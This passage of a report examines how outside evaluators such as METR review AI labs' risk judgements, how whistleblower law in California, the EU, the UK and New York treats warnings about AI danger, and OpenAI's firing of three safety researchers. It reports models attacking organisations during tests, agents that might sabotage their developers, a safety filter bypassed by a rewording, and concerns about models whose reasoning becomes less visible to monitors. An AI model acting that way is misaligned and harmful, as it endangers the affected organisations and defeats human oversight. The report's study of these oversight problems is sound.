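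Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where the company stood in relation to its policy. By the time METR published its outside opinion on July's models, Anthropic had finished training two more.

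### Who controls what the reviewers publish?

When METR reviewed the February report, Anthropic could redact sensitive information and veto the whole review. It used neither power. METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

In October, METR published a lighter review of the August report's misalignment section, and Anthropic still had a veto. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, wrote that they had worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made small changes after its feedback but changed no conclusions.

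The November investigation went much deeper. METR had internal benchmark scores, data on training and computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews with key employees. In return, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, which was about 100 pages long, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material.

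McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up their own research, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. This is a good reason to keep some details from the public, but it applies less to a second reviewer bound by the same confidentiality rules, who could check METR's reasoning without revealing anything.

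Anthropic has since agreed to give reviewers more freedom. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture.

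This may help dissenters more than the formal review process does. Anthropic's staff can share almost any information with the METR team, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. If the invented researcher worked at Anthropic, they could explain the test's weakness to an outside evaluator in the same office, who could examine the evidence and decide whether to publish anything about it. The researcher would not have to leak anything or accuse a colleague of breaking a rule.

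But six people can't investigate every complaint, and METR did not review the chemical and biological weapons sections of the February report. For biology, the researcher might need SecureBio, which is also working with Anthropic. Punto Informatico reports that Anthropic is sorting its evaluators into three tiers by access and whether they need authorisation to publish, so another evaluator may have less freedom than METR.

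### Reviews across companies and after accidents

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might deliberately cause harm there. The companies let METR test internal models and read their written reasoning. METR looked at what harmful actions the agents could take, why they might try and whether they would have the opportunity. It also surveyed 349 technical staff about how they used AI at work, but did not ask them the question that Anthropic had put to 16 of its employees.

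METR gave each company a private report. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could then approve which of their non-public evidence appeared in the public version, but they had no editorial control. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing else important to its conclusions.

In this project, METR could form its own view of the danger instead of checking a company's argument. That makes it easier to notice a risk missing from a company's framework. But the exercise covered one kind of risk during one month, and would have missed a weak biology test.

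A company can also commission an investigation after an accident, as OpenAI did when it asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse how its models had behaved during the Hugging Face breach. But OpenAI limited the analysis to one week in July, which left out the earlier warnings that matter most to dissenting employees. A broader investigation would have needed emails and interviews as well as records of the models' behaviour.

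### Questions from people without inside access

Anyone can criticise a risk judgement using the documents a company publishes, without getting permission or signing a confidentiality agreement. Critics such as thezvi and The Next Web can notice when a company rewrites a threshold or draws a strong conclusion from weak evidence, but they can't check much of what they read. GovAI values the Risk Reports for their transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. For example, an outsider reading the February report would not have known how Anthropic had worded its survey.

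Insiders know these details but usually can't publish them. The whistleblower non-profit AIWI set up a service called Third Opinion, which was meant to let insiders ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. Anyone who wants to use it should first check with AIWI that it is still running.

The hypothetical researcher could ask an outside expert how much access to tools usually raises a model's score on biology questions. The researcher might drop the complaint if the expert said it usually makes little difference, but would have a stronger case to take to Compliance or the board if the expert thought it could matter a great deal. The expert could not judge the lab's actual test without seeing it. Even a general question can reveal something about a company's work if no other company is working on the subject.

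Members of Congress can also ask questions, but a company might not answer them. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had attacked three organisations during tests, House members asked it for information. In a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, they called Anthropic's unwillingness to provide the information "deeply concerning". They asked whether it would hold off on comparable training runs or releases until METR had finished reviewing the incidents, and whether it would publish METR's findings in full.

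A letter can't force a company to do either. A congressional committee can legally demand documents or testimony through a subpoena, and thezvi has backed a suggestion that Congress subpoena METR's full November report. Legislators could then see the redacted evidence, but they would still need experts to interpret it.

### Can any of these reviewers reverse a decision?

| Route | What the reviewer sees | Main limits | Power over the decision |
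|---|---|---|---|
| External review under Anthropic's policy | A private Risk Report, with redactions only for legal reasons | Must keep confidential information secret | None |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | Some redactions; only six people | None |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Internal models and evidence at four companies | One kind of risk; companies approve the release of their evidence | None |
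| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face breach | The models' behaviour | Only 7 to 13 July | None |
| Critics using public documents | What the company publishes | Can't check redacted evidence | None |
| Third Opinion | What an insider can safely describe | The expert can't examine the test | None |
| Letters from Congress | What the company chooses to provide | The company can decline to answer | None, unless legislators take further action |
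| Government testing | Whatever access the government obtains | Access can depend on politics | Can delay or restrict a release in practice |

Private reviewers can only try to persuade a company to accept their judgements. Anthropic says it wants those judgements to carry "significant weight" with its employees and the public. A company would find it hard to ignore a report that called a model unacceptably dangerous, but its executives could still go ahead. Even the embedded evaluators work under a voluntary arrangement. In an accord signed at the White House, Anthropic and other companies promised to work with independent evaluators, but thezvi describes the accord in *AI #188* as only "morally binding".

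Governments have come closest to overruling a lab. In 2026, OpenAI limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the request of the US government, which wanted time to assess the model's capabilities. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that, before its request to OpenAI, the government had directed Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of concerns about their hacking abilities.

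These interventions concerned who could use a model and did not settle whether a lab's own risk judgement was sound. Government testers can also lose their access. In October 2026, thezvi reported that the White House was cutting off the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Two issues later, thezvi's *AI #190* reported that the institute had regained access.

Testing by a government institute could still help the hypothetical researcher more than another review of the paperwork would. If the institute received the model before release, it could give the model tools, ask each question many times and see whether the score crossed the threshold. It could do this without finding that anyone at the lab had broken a rule, but it would have to know that the original test was weak or think to run a stronger one.

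## When does the law protect a warning about danger rather than a violation?

Since January 2026, California has protected some AI lab employees who warn about a catastrophic danger, even if nobody broke a rule. British law and New York's general labour law also protect certain warnings about danger, with no minimum number of victims. European Union law protects reports of breaches. A US federal bill that would protect warnings about danger has not passed. None of these laws requires anyone to repeat a disputed test.

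A disclosure is protected if the law bars an employer from punishing the person who made it. Whether a warning qualifies depends on its content and on who receives it.

### California's two grounds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. The law applies to companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

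The Act forbids these companies to retaliate against a "covered employee" for certain disclosures, or to prevent the disclosures by contract or policy. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the employee to have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows one of two things:

1. The company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk.
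2. The company has violated the Act's transparency rules.

The second ground covers most reports of safety framework violations. A large developer must publish a framework and comply with it, so a team that skips a test the framework requires puts the company in breach of state law. The company also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The first ground contains no reference to rules, so an employee who warns about this kind of danger doesn't have to name a breach. Scientific dissent can therefore qualify.

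But only some employees can use this ground. SB 53 covers those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as deaths caused by loss of control of a model. A researcher who tests models for biological weapons risk should qualify. An engineer who builds a shopping feature and finds the same problem might not. That engineer could still report a violation under section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. California may therefore protect staff outside risk work only when they report a violation. SB 53's definition of a covered employee also doesn't mention contractors or former employees.

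### What counts as a catastrophic risk?

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
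- carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The definition also leaves out risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form without an AI model.

These limits exclude some serious harm. The Tumbler Ridge shooting killed or injured 35 people, which is below the threshold. A user who describes violence to a chatbot also doesn't fit any of the three categories. Even if SB 53 had been in force in June 2025, the OpenAI employees who wanted to alert the police could not have relied on its danger ground.

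The threshold applies to harm that could happen, so a researcher doesn't have to wait until harm occurs. The researcher doesn't have to be right either. "Reasonable cause" generally means that a reasonable person who knew the same facts could have reached the same belief, so strong conviction alone is not enough.

SB 53 doesn't define "specific" or "substantial". US law has long used nearly the same wording to protect federal employees, and in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might occur and how bad it would be. California's courts don't have to follow that approach, but it suggests how they might separate a warning about a particular model from a general belief that AI companies are moving too fast. Sayidali and colleagues note that the federal courts have not required a catastrophe. SB 53 ties the danger to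 its definition of catastrophic risk, so it does require the risk of one.

### A safeguard that fails

Suppose a lab sells access to a model that can provide detailed information about pathogens, and relies on a filter to block dangerous requests. The filter passed the tests that the lab's framework required. A researcher on the safeguards team later finds that a simple rewording gets past it in 45 of 50 attempts. Specialists confirm that the answers would give an attacker expert-level help with a pathogen that could kill thousands.

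The executives read the results and keep selling the model. They plan to fix the filter in three months and think few users will discover the rewording before then. Nobody has broken the framework, because it leaves this judgement to the executives.

This researcher has a strong claim to protection under the danger ground. Assessing such risks is part of the researcher's job, and the logs provide reasonable cause. The danger is specific because one filter has a known failure and the threat is identifiable. It is substantial because many people could die and anyone with an account could try the rewording.

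The company could reply that an attacker would still need laboratory skills that few people have, or that textbooks contain the same information. Even if it is right, it could break the law by firing the researcher for the warning, because the researcher doesn't have to be right about the risk to be protected from retaliation.

### An evaluation that proves too little

Suppose another lab tests whether its model can help a novice make a biological weapon. It asks 40 questions and sets the capability threshold at 50 percent correct. The model answers 18 correctly, or 45 percent, and the executives conclude that it is below the threshold. A researcher points out that, with only 40 questions, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 30 to 60 percent, so the test can't show which side of the threshold the model is on.

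The researcher is right about the statistics but probably isn't protected under the danger ground. The small sample shows that the lab doesn't know how dangerous the model is, not that the model is dangerous. If the researcher ran 400 more questions and the model scored 62 percent, the warning would be much stronger, especially if the lab had no good safeguards.

The violation ground might apply if the framework required a larger sample, or if the lab had announced that the test ruled out the ability, since that could be a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. But the Act exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A lab that published its sample size and called the result uncertain would face little legal risk.

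The invented case, in which a researcher objects that the model was tested without tools, falls somewhere between these two examples. If tools had raised similar models' scores by 20 percentage points, and this model scored 5 points below the threshold, the researcher would have some evidence of danger. Without such evidence, the complaint is mostly about uncertainty.

California's law therefore protects dissent least when it would be easiest to resolve. The researcher may need another test to gain protection, but the lab controls access to the model and decides whether to run one. There is some reason for this limit, since scientists criticise each other's sample sizes all the time, and a law that treated every such criticism as a public danger would send confidential material to the authorities over ordinary disagreements. Legislators could reduce the problem by also protecting employees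 who ask internally for a test that could reveal a catastrophic risk.

### Who can receive the warning in California?

An employee can make a protected disclosure to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. Both the Act and OpenAI's own policy let employees go to the authorities without first notifying the company.

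Large developers must also run an internal channel that accepts anonymous disclosures. An employee can use it if they believe in good faith that the information indicates a catastrophic danger or a violation. This standard seems easier to meet than "reasonable cause", but the ban on retaliation depends on reasonable cause, so an employee who uses the channel would still want to meet it.

The company must update the person every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

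For the researcher who found the hole in the filter, this channel is better than OpenAI's policy on safety concerns, which sets no deadlines and does not guarantee that the board will hear about a concern. It would also get the warning to Anthropic's directors without the researcher having to allege noncompliance or wait for the next Risk Report. But a quarterly update could easily arrive after a release. The researcher with the small sample could honestly use the channel only if they believed that the model posed a serious danger.

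In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) welcomed the Act's provisions for internal reporting and its requirement that companies tell employees their rights. A company must either display a notice at work or send one to each covered employee every year. The notice matters because an employee who doesn't know who is permitted to receive a report could easily choose the wrong recipient.

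### What happens if the company retaliates?

An employee who sues has to show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. Sayidali and colleagues describe how difficult it is to prove retaliation, and these rules make it easier.

A court can also order temporary relief before the case ends. In deciding, it must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other employees from speaking up. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. The company may have to pay a successful employee's legal fees, and the employee can also seek remedies under other California laws.

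### The European Union protects reports of breaches

The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws. These have included the AI Act since 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Before then, people who reported breaches of the Act had to rely mainly on confidentiality, unless their report also concerned a subject the Directive already covered, such as product safety or privacy.

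The directive protects a reporter only if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and concerned a breach, so a warning about danger alone is not enough. But its definition of a breach includes conduct that defeats "the object or the purpose" of the rules, which leaves some room for a complaint about a company that technically complies.

The AI Act's rules may matter more to a dissenting scientist. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". The researcher who objects to the 40-question test could argue that a competent laboratory would have used a larger sample, and that the test therefore did not meet the legal standard. The objection could support a stronger claim in Europe than in California. The company could answer that specialists have not agreed on a minimum sample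 size.

People with a professional connection to an AI developer can report to the EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules, through the European Commission's online *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. They can write in any EU language and attach supporting documents. They can also stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The office should tell them what it has done within three months, or within six in exceptional circumstances.

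Not everyone who can use the tool can count on protection from retaliation. AIWI explains that the directive protects people whose contracts come under EU law. An employee in San Francisco could report an AI Act breach to Brussels, but if the company fired them for it, they would probably have to rely on American law.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that the AI Office began enforcing the Act on 2 August. The EU has postponed the main requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as some hiring software, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The delay doesn't apply to the duties for general-purpose models, the ones that matter for most disputes over a lab's risk judgement.

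### British law covers danger to a single person

The UK has no special whistleblower law for AI, but its general law is in some ways better for dissenters than California's. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects a worker who reasonably believes that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show, among other things, that the health or safety of "any individual" has been, is being or is likely to be endangered. The worker doesn't need to allege a crime or point to 50 possible victims.

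The researcher with the failed filter would have a good case. The other researcher could have trouble with the word "likely". In *Kraus v Penna*, a case about a feared breach of a legal duty, the Employment Appeal Tribunal took "likely" to require more than a possibility, and a small sample shows only that the model might be dangerous. But a person can be in danger even if the harm itself is improbable, so a tribunal might be more willing to protect a warning about a rare catastrophe.

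Workers can disclose to their employer or to a "prescribed person", an official body on a government list. One such body is the Health and Safety Executive, whose remit includes dangers to the public from people's work, though it is not generally seen as a specialist in AI evaluations. The law also voids contract terms that would prevent a protected disclosure. The lifetime ban on criticism that DeepMind researchers protested against could not lawfully stop them from making a protected disclosure, but it might still restrict criticism that doesn't qualify.

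### New York's AI law leaves whistleblowers out

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, regulates many of the same companies as California's SB 53. The law firm Davis Polk lists its lack of whistleblower protections among the main differences between the two laws. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that earlier drafts included them. The governor signed the original version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

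Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects employees who reasonably believe that an employer's activity poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", whether or not the activity is illegal. It also covers former employees and independent contractors, and isn't limited to people who work on risk. They can report the danger to a supervisor or a public body, but they generally have to make a good-faith effort to notify the employer before going to a public body.

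New York therefore protects a wider range of warnings about AI danger than California does, through section 740, a law that wasn't written for AI. The provisions missing from the RAISE Act may matter less than they seem to as a result. But New York doesn't require labs to offer an anonymous channel that reports to the board, and section 740 won't help most researchers at companies based in San Francisco.

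### The federal bill would protect more people

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, and the Senate referred it to committee (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). The bill defines an "AI violation" to include both a breach of federal law and "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) also presents these as separate grounds.

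The filter researcher could use the danger ground without estimating how many people might die. The executives knew about the failure and left the model on sale for three months, so the researcher could reasonably call their response inadequate. The federal bill would also protect warnings about dangers that SB 53 leaves out. Sayidali and colleagues find it unclear whether current law would have protected a hypothetical OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face breach and warned the government. Under SB 53, the employee would have needed reasonable cause to expect more than 50 serious casualties or $1 billion in damage, a minimum the federal bill does not set.

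It would be less help to the researcher with the small sample, who can show that the lab responded carelessly to a possible danger but not that the danger is substantial. The dispute would probably be about the word "appropriately", and a court would need experts to help settle it.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, as introduced in the U.S. Senate, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could go to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, or people inside the company with authority to act. Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor and could go to federal court if the Secretary issued no final decision within 180 days. Remedies would include getting the job back and twice the lost pay. A company could not use an employment contract to waive these rights or force the dispute into arbitration first.

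The bill was still pending in early November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. He and Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. If neither becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to start again in the next one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. Three of the bill's original sponsors are Democrats, but a new majority doesn't guarantee a vote.

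| Law | Does danger count without a breach? | Main recipients | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic | Attorney general, federal authorities, certain people in the company | In force |
| EU directive and AI Act | No | The company and public authorities | In force for AI Act breaches since August |
| UK Employment Rights Act | Yes, if anyone's health or safety is likely to be in danger | Employer and prescribed persons | In force |
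| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Supervisors and public bodies | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Has no whistleblower protections | None | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes, if the response to a substantial and specific danger was inadequate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, certain people in the company | Not law |

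### Could Washington override SB 53?

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, but no federal law has done so yet. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Federal Trade Commission later sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules could displace some of these laws.

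Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these steps is a statute. The order can lead to lawsuits and withhold some federal money from states, but it doesn't cancel an employee's rights under SB 53.

The FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced in July, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the office of Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. But in November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would leave stronger state laws in force. On 2 December, Keith (2026) wrote in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*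 that there was no comprehensive federal legislation.

The three areas named in the July bill don't include protection from retaliation. If Congress replaced California's transparency rules but left its employment rules alone, employees could still report a catastrophic danger, the ground that covers dissent, but they would have fewer state rules whose violation they could report.

### What protection leaves undone

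The law can protect an employee's job without requiring the company to change its judgement of the risk. Under SB 53, a large developer must send updates on its investigation, but it doesn't have to rerun a test, bring in an outside expert or answer the scientific argument.

The attorney general can't force a new test under the Act either. The office can sue a large developer for breaking the transparency rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If the filter researcher is right that nobody broke a rule, the attorney general could sue under the Act only if the developer retaliated against the researcher. The office may pass the warning to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or a state agency, and one of them might have the power or influence to act. Starting in 2027, the attorney general's annual summary of employee reports may show how often people use the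 law.

The EU goes further here because the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model itself, including to investigate systemic risks, and appoint independent experts to help. The office doesn't have to evaluate a model whenever someone reports a weak test, but the warning can still reach an authority able to check the science. The EU's protection for the person who sends the warning is narrower than California's.

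An employee can also lose the protection by choosing the wrong recipient. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists journalists or private evaluators such as METR. "Right to Warn" called for a route to an independent organisation with relevant expertise, but California did not create one. Anthropic allows its staff to talk to METR's team inside the company, but SB 53 would not give them a right to continue if Anthropic withdrew that permission.

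British and EU law can protect disclosures to the press, but on stricter conditions. In the UK, the worker must usually believe the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must have a good reason for not relying on the employer or a prescribed person alone. The disclosure must also be reasonable in the circumstances. The EU directive generally protects someone who goes public after an authority has failed to take appropriate action in time, or who reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.

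It is reasonable to treat the press differently because if a newspaper printed the filter researcher's exact rewording, attackers could use it before the lab fixed the filter. This argument is much weaker for an evaluator who has agreed to keep the details secret and can test the filter. An attorney general's office has more legal power than such an evaluator, but it would probably have to find an expert to tell whether the researcher was right.

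## What happened to researchers who took their disagreement outside the company?

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, around 1 October 2026, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers deny this and believe the company punished them for speaking up about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so people outside the company can't tell who is right. Jacob Coxon of Anthropic and David Robinson of OpenAI resigned within about a month of each other that autumn and publicly criticised the industry's pace and culture rather than alleging a broken rule.

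### What the three researchers wanted

According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, Korbak worked on OpenAI's safety team, while Wang and Balesni worked on alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper on the "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They argued that this text gives people a rare view of how AI agents make decisions and that developers should preserve it. Wang was a co-author, along with senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

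By the summer of 2026, staff at several companies were discussing designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. The fullest account of what followed is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* story. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal that companies not adopt such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

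By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it. He then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets. Their scientific dissent took the form of seeking a new rule, since OpenAI could have built a less readable model without breaking any existing one.

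Korbak also disagreed with colleagues about how much METR should see when it investigated the Hugging Face breach. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property away from outside groups. Korbak warned internally that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and made Korbak its main technical contact for it. METR's team, which included Greenblatt as a contractor, worked from OpenAI's offices for six days. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

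### The leak inquiry

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made the model more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", though he also worried publicly about a race to build models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks, OpenAI began looking for the source of the story.

The company's security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They saw on the phones that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI fired the three in simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. Greenblatt, who has since joined METR, denies giving confidential information to The Information.

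OpenAI had good reasons to take a leak seriously. A rival could copy a leaked model design. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* also notes that the dismissals came only weeks after the arrest of someone accused of bugging sensitive meetings at the company.

The two sides agree on some of the facts:

| | OpenAI's position | The researchers' position | What neither side disputes |
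|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | All three broke policy more than once, and not only in work with an outside evaluator | They never shared it outside the company and were not the source of the Astra story | OpenAI has not said publicly what the information was |
| Signal | OpenAI had not approved it, but its use was not the sole reason | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice | Some of the researchers used them |
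| Contact with outside groups | Staff may work with them, within the company's procedures | Board members and executives knew about the contacts | OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR |
| An executive's email | The access itself was not a problem | Wang opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it | Wang still had access to the inbox |
| Reason for the dismissals | Mishandled information and a breach of trust | Their safety advocacy or their work with outsiders | OpenAI dismissed all three at about the same time |

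Wang says OpenAI told her the reason was that she had repeatedly accessed the executive's email. She had once needed the inbox for work, and says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access. If OpenAI had no problem with the access, it presumably objected to something else she did, but it has not said what.

### Was the stated reason a pretext?

The researchers' best evidence is the poor explanation OpenAI gave them. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. Balesni says the company told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, a reprint of an NPR story, he invited OpenAI to put any specific concerns in writing and predicted that it would not, because the firing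 was "pretextual".

All three had also been unusually prominent. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* (thezvi), a commentator credits them with central roles in the campaign to slow AI development, the Hugging Face investigation and the effort to keep models readable. It would be quite a coincidence if a search for a leak found serious misconduct by exactly these three. But they were also the people most likely to be talking to outside researchers, so an honest inquiry would have looked at them early.

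OpenAI had tolerated a good deal of criticism before this. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. The company's research leaders said on 9 October that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They said the investigation had found a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers described in their letter. They added that OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026) reprints their statement.

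The dismissals may also have been an honest mistake, neither justified nor a pretext, if OpenAI sincerely suspected a leak, saw that messages had been deleted and drew the wrong conclusion. Balesni wrote later in October that part of him wished it had been a badly run investigation "mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Disappearing messages make such a mistake more likely, because an innocent person can no longer produce the conversation that would clear them.

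A similar dispute in 2024 made many people sceptical of OpenAI's account. The company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner that April over an alleged leak, and he replied that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also says he had taken security concerns to the board. His case is weak evidence about a different investigation two years later, but he at least says OpenAI told him which act he was fired for, so other people could judge whether the punishment was reasonable.

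Joshua Achiam, who was OpenAI's chief futurist until he left in July, made much the same point about the 2026 dismissals. He did not think safety researchers should have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but he wrote that it was crucial to know what type of information the dismissed researchers had allegedly mishandled. He is right, because sending a competitor the design of Astra would justify dismissal at almost any company, while telling an authorised evaluator slightly too much about a monitoring tool probably would not. OpenAI could describe the type of information without revealing it, or let an independent lawyer read the file and publish only a conclusion.

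### The letter and what came of it

On 8 October, the three posted a letter to OpenAI's board members, its Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring outside safety auditors into the company, to preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models, and to let its researchers keep talking openly with outside experts. They also wanted OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations.

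In an open letter, the fired OpenAI safety researchers wrote that they had acted within the working norms of the time and worried that those norms were now shifting (Engadget, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). The letter also describes how Balesni carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

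OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed with the recommendations. As thezvi observes, it would have said this whether or not it meant it, since no AI company would announce that it opposed open dialogue. OpenAI's conduct is better evidence of its position. Later in October, it announced a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers had worked inside the company to assess its safety systems, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. So there was no public break with METR of the kind the three had feared.

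The effect on the remaining staff is harder to measure. Korbak says former colleagues have told the three that they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns, and Wang worries that employees will be too frightened to tell auditors what is going on. Korbak and Wang have an obvious interest in saying this, but the worry is plausible, because even an auditor who works inside the company learns much less if employees think a conversation could get them fired.

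Representative Greg Casar said it looked as though OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers" and promised to send the company a transparency demand, Common Dreams reported. Before the dismissals, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) had asked OpenAI when the SSC learned about its agents' attacks on other organisations, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. By early December, there was no public sign of a lawsuit, a settlement or an official inquiry into the dismissals themselves. A court case might force OpenAI to disclose its evidence. California's SB 53 might protect the three for what they told executives about catastrophic risks, though not for what they told METR or Redwood.

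### Why outsiders can't settle the technical dispute

OpenAI's investigators asked how the researchers had handled information, which is a separate question from whether the new model designs are dangerous. Outsiders would find it hard to judge the danger even if they knew everything about the Signal chats.

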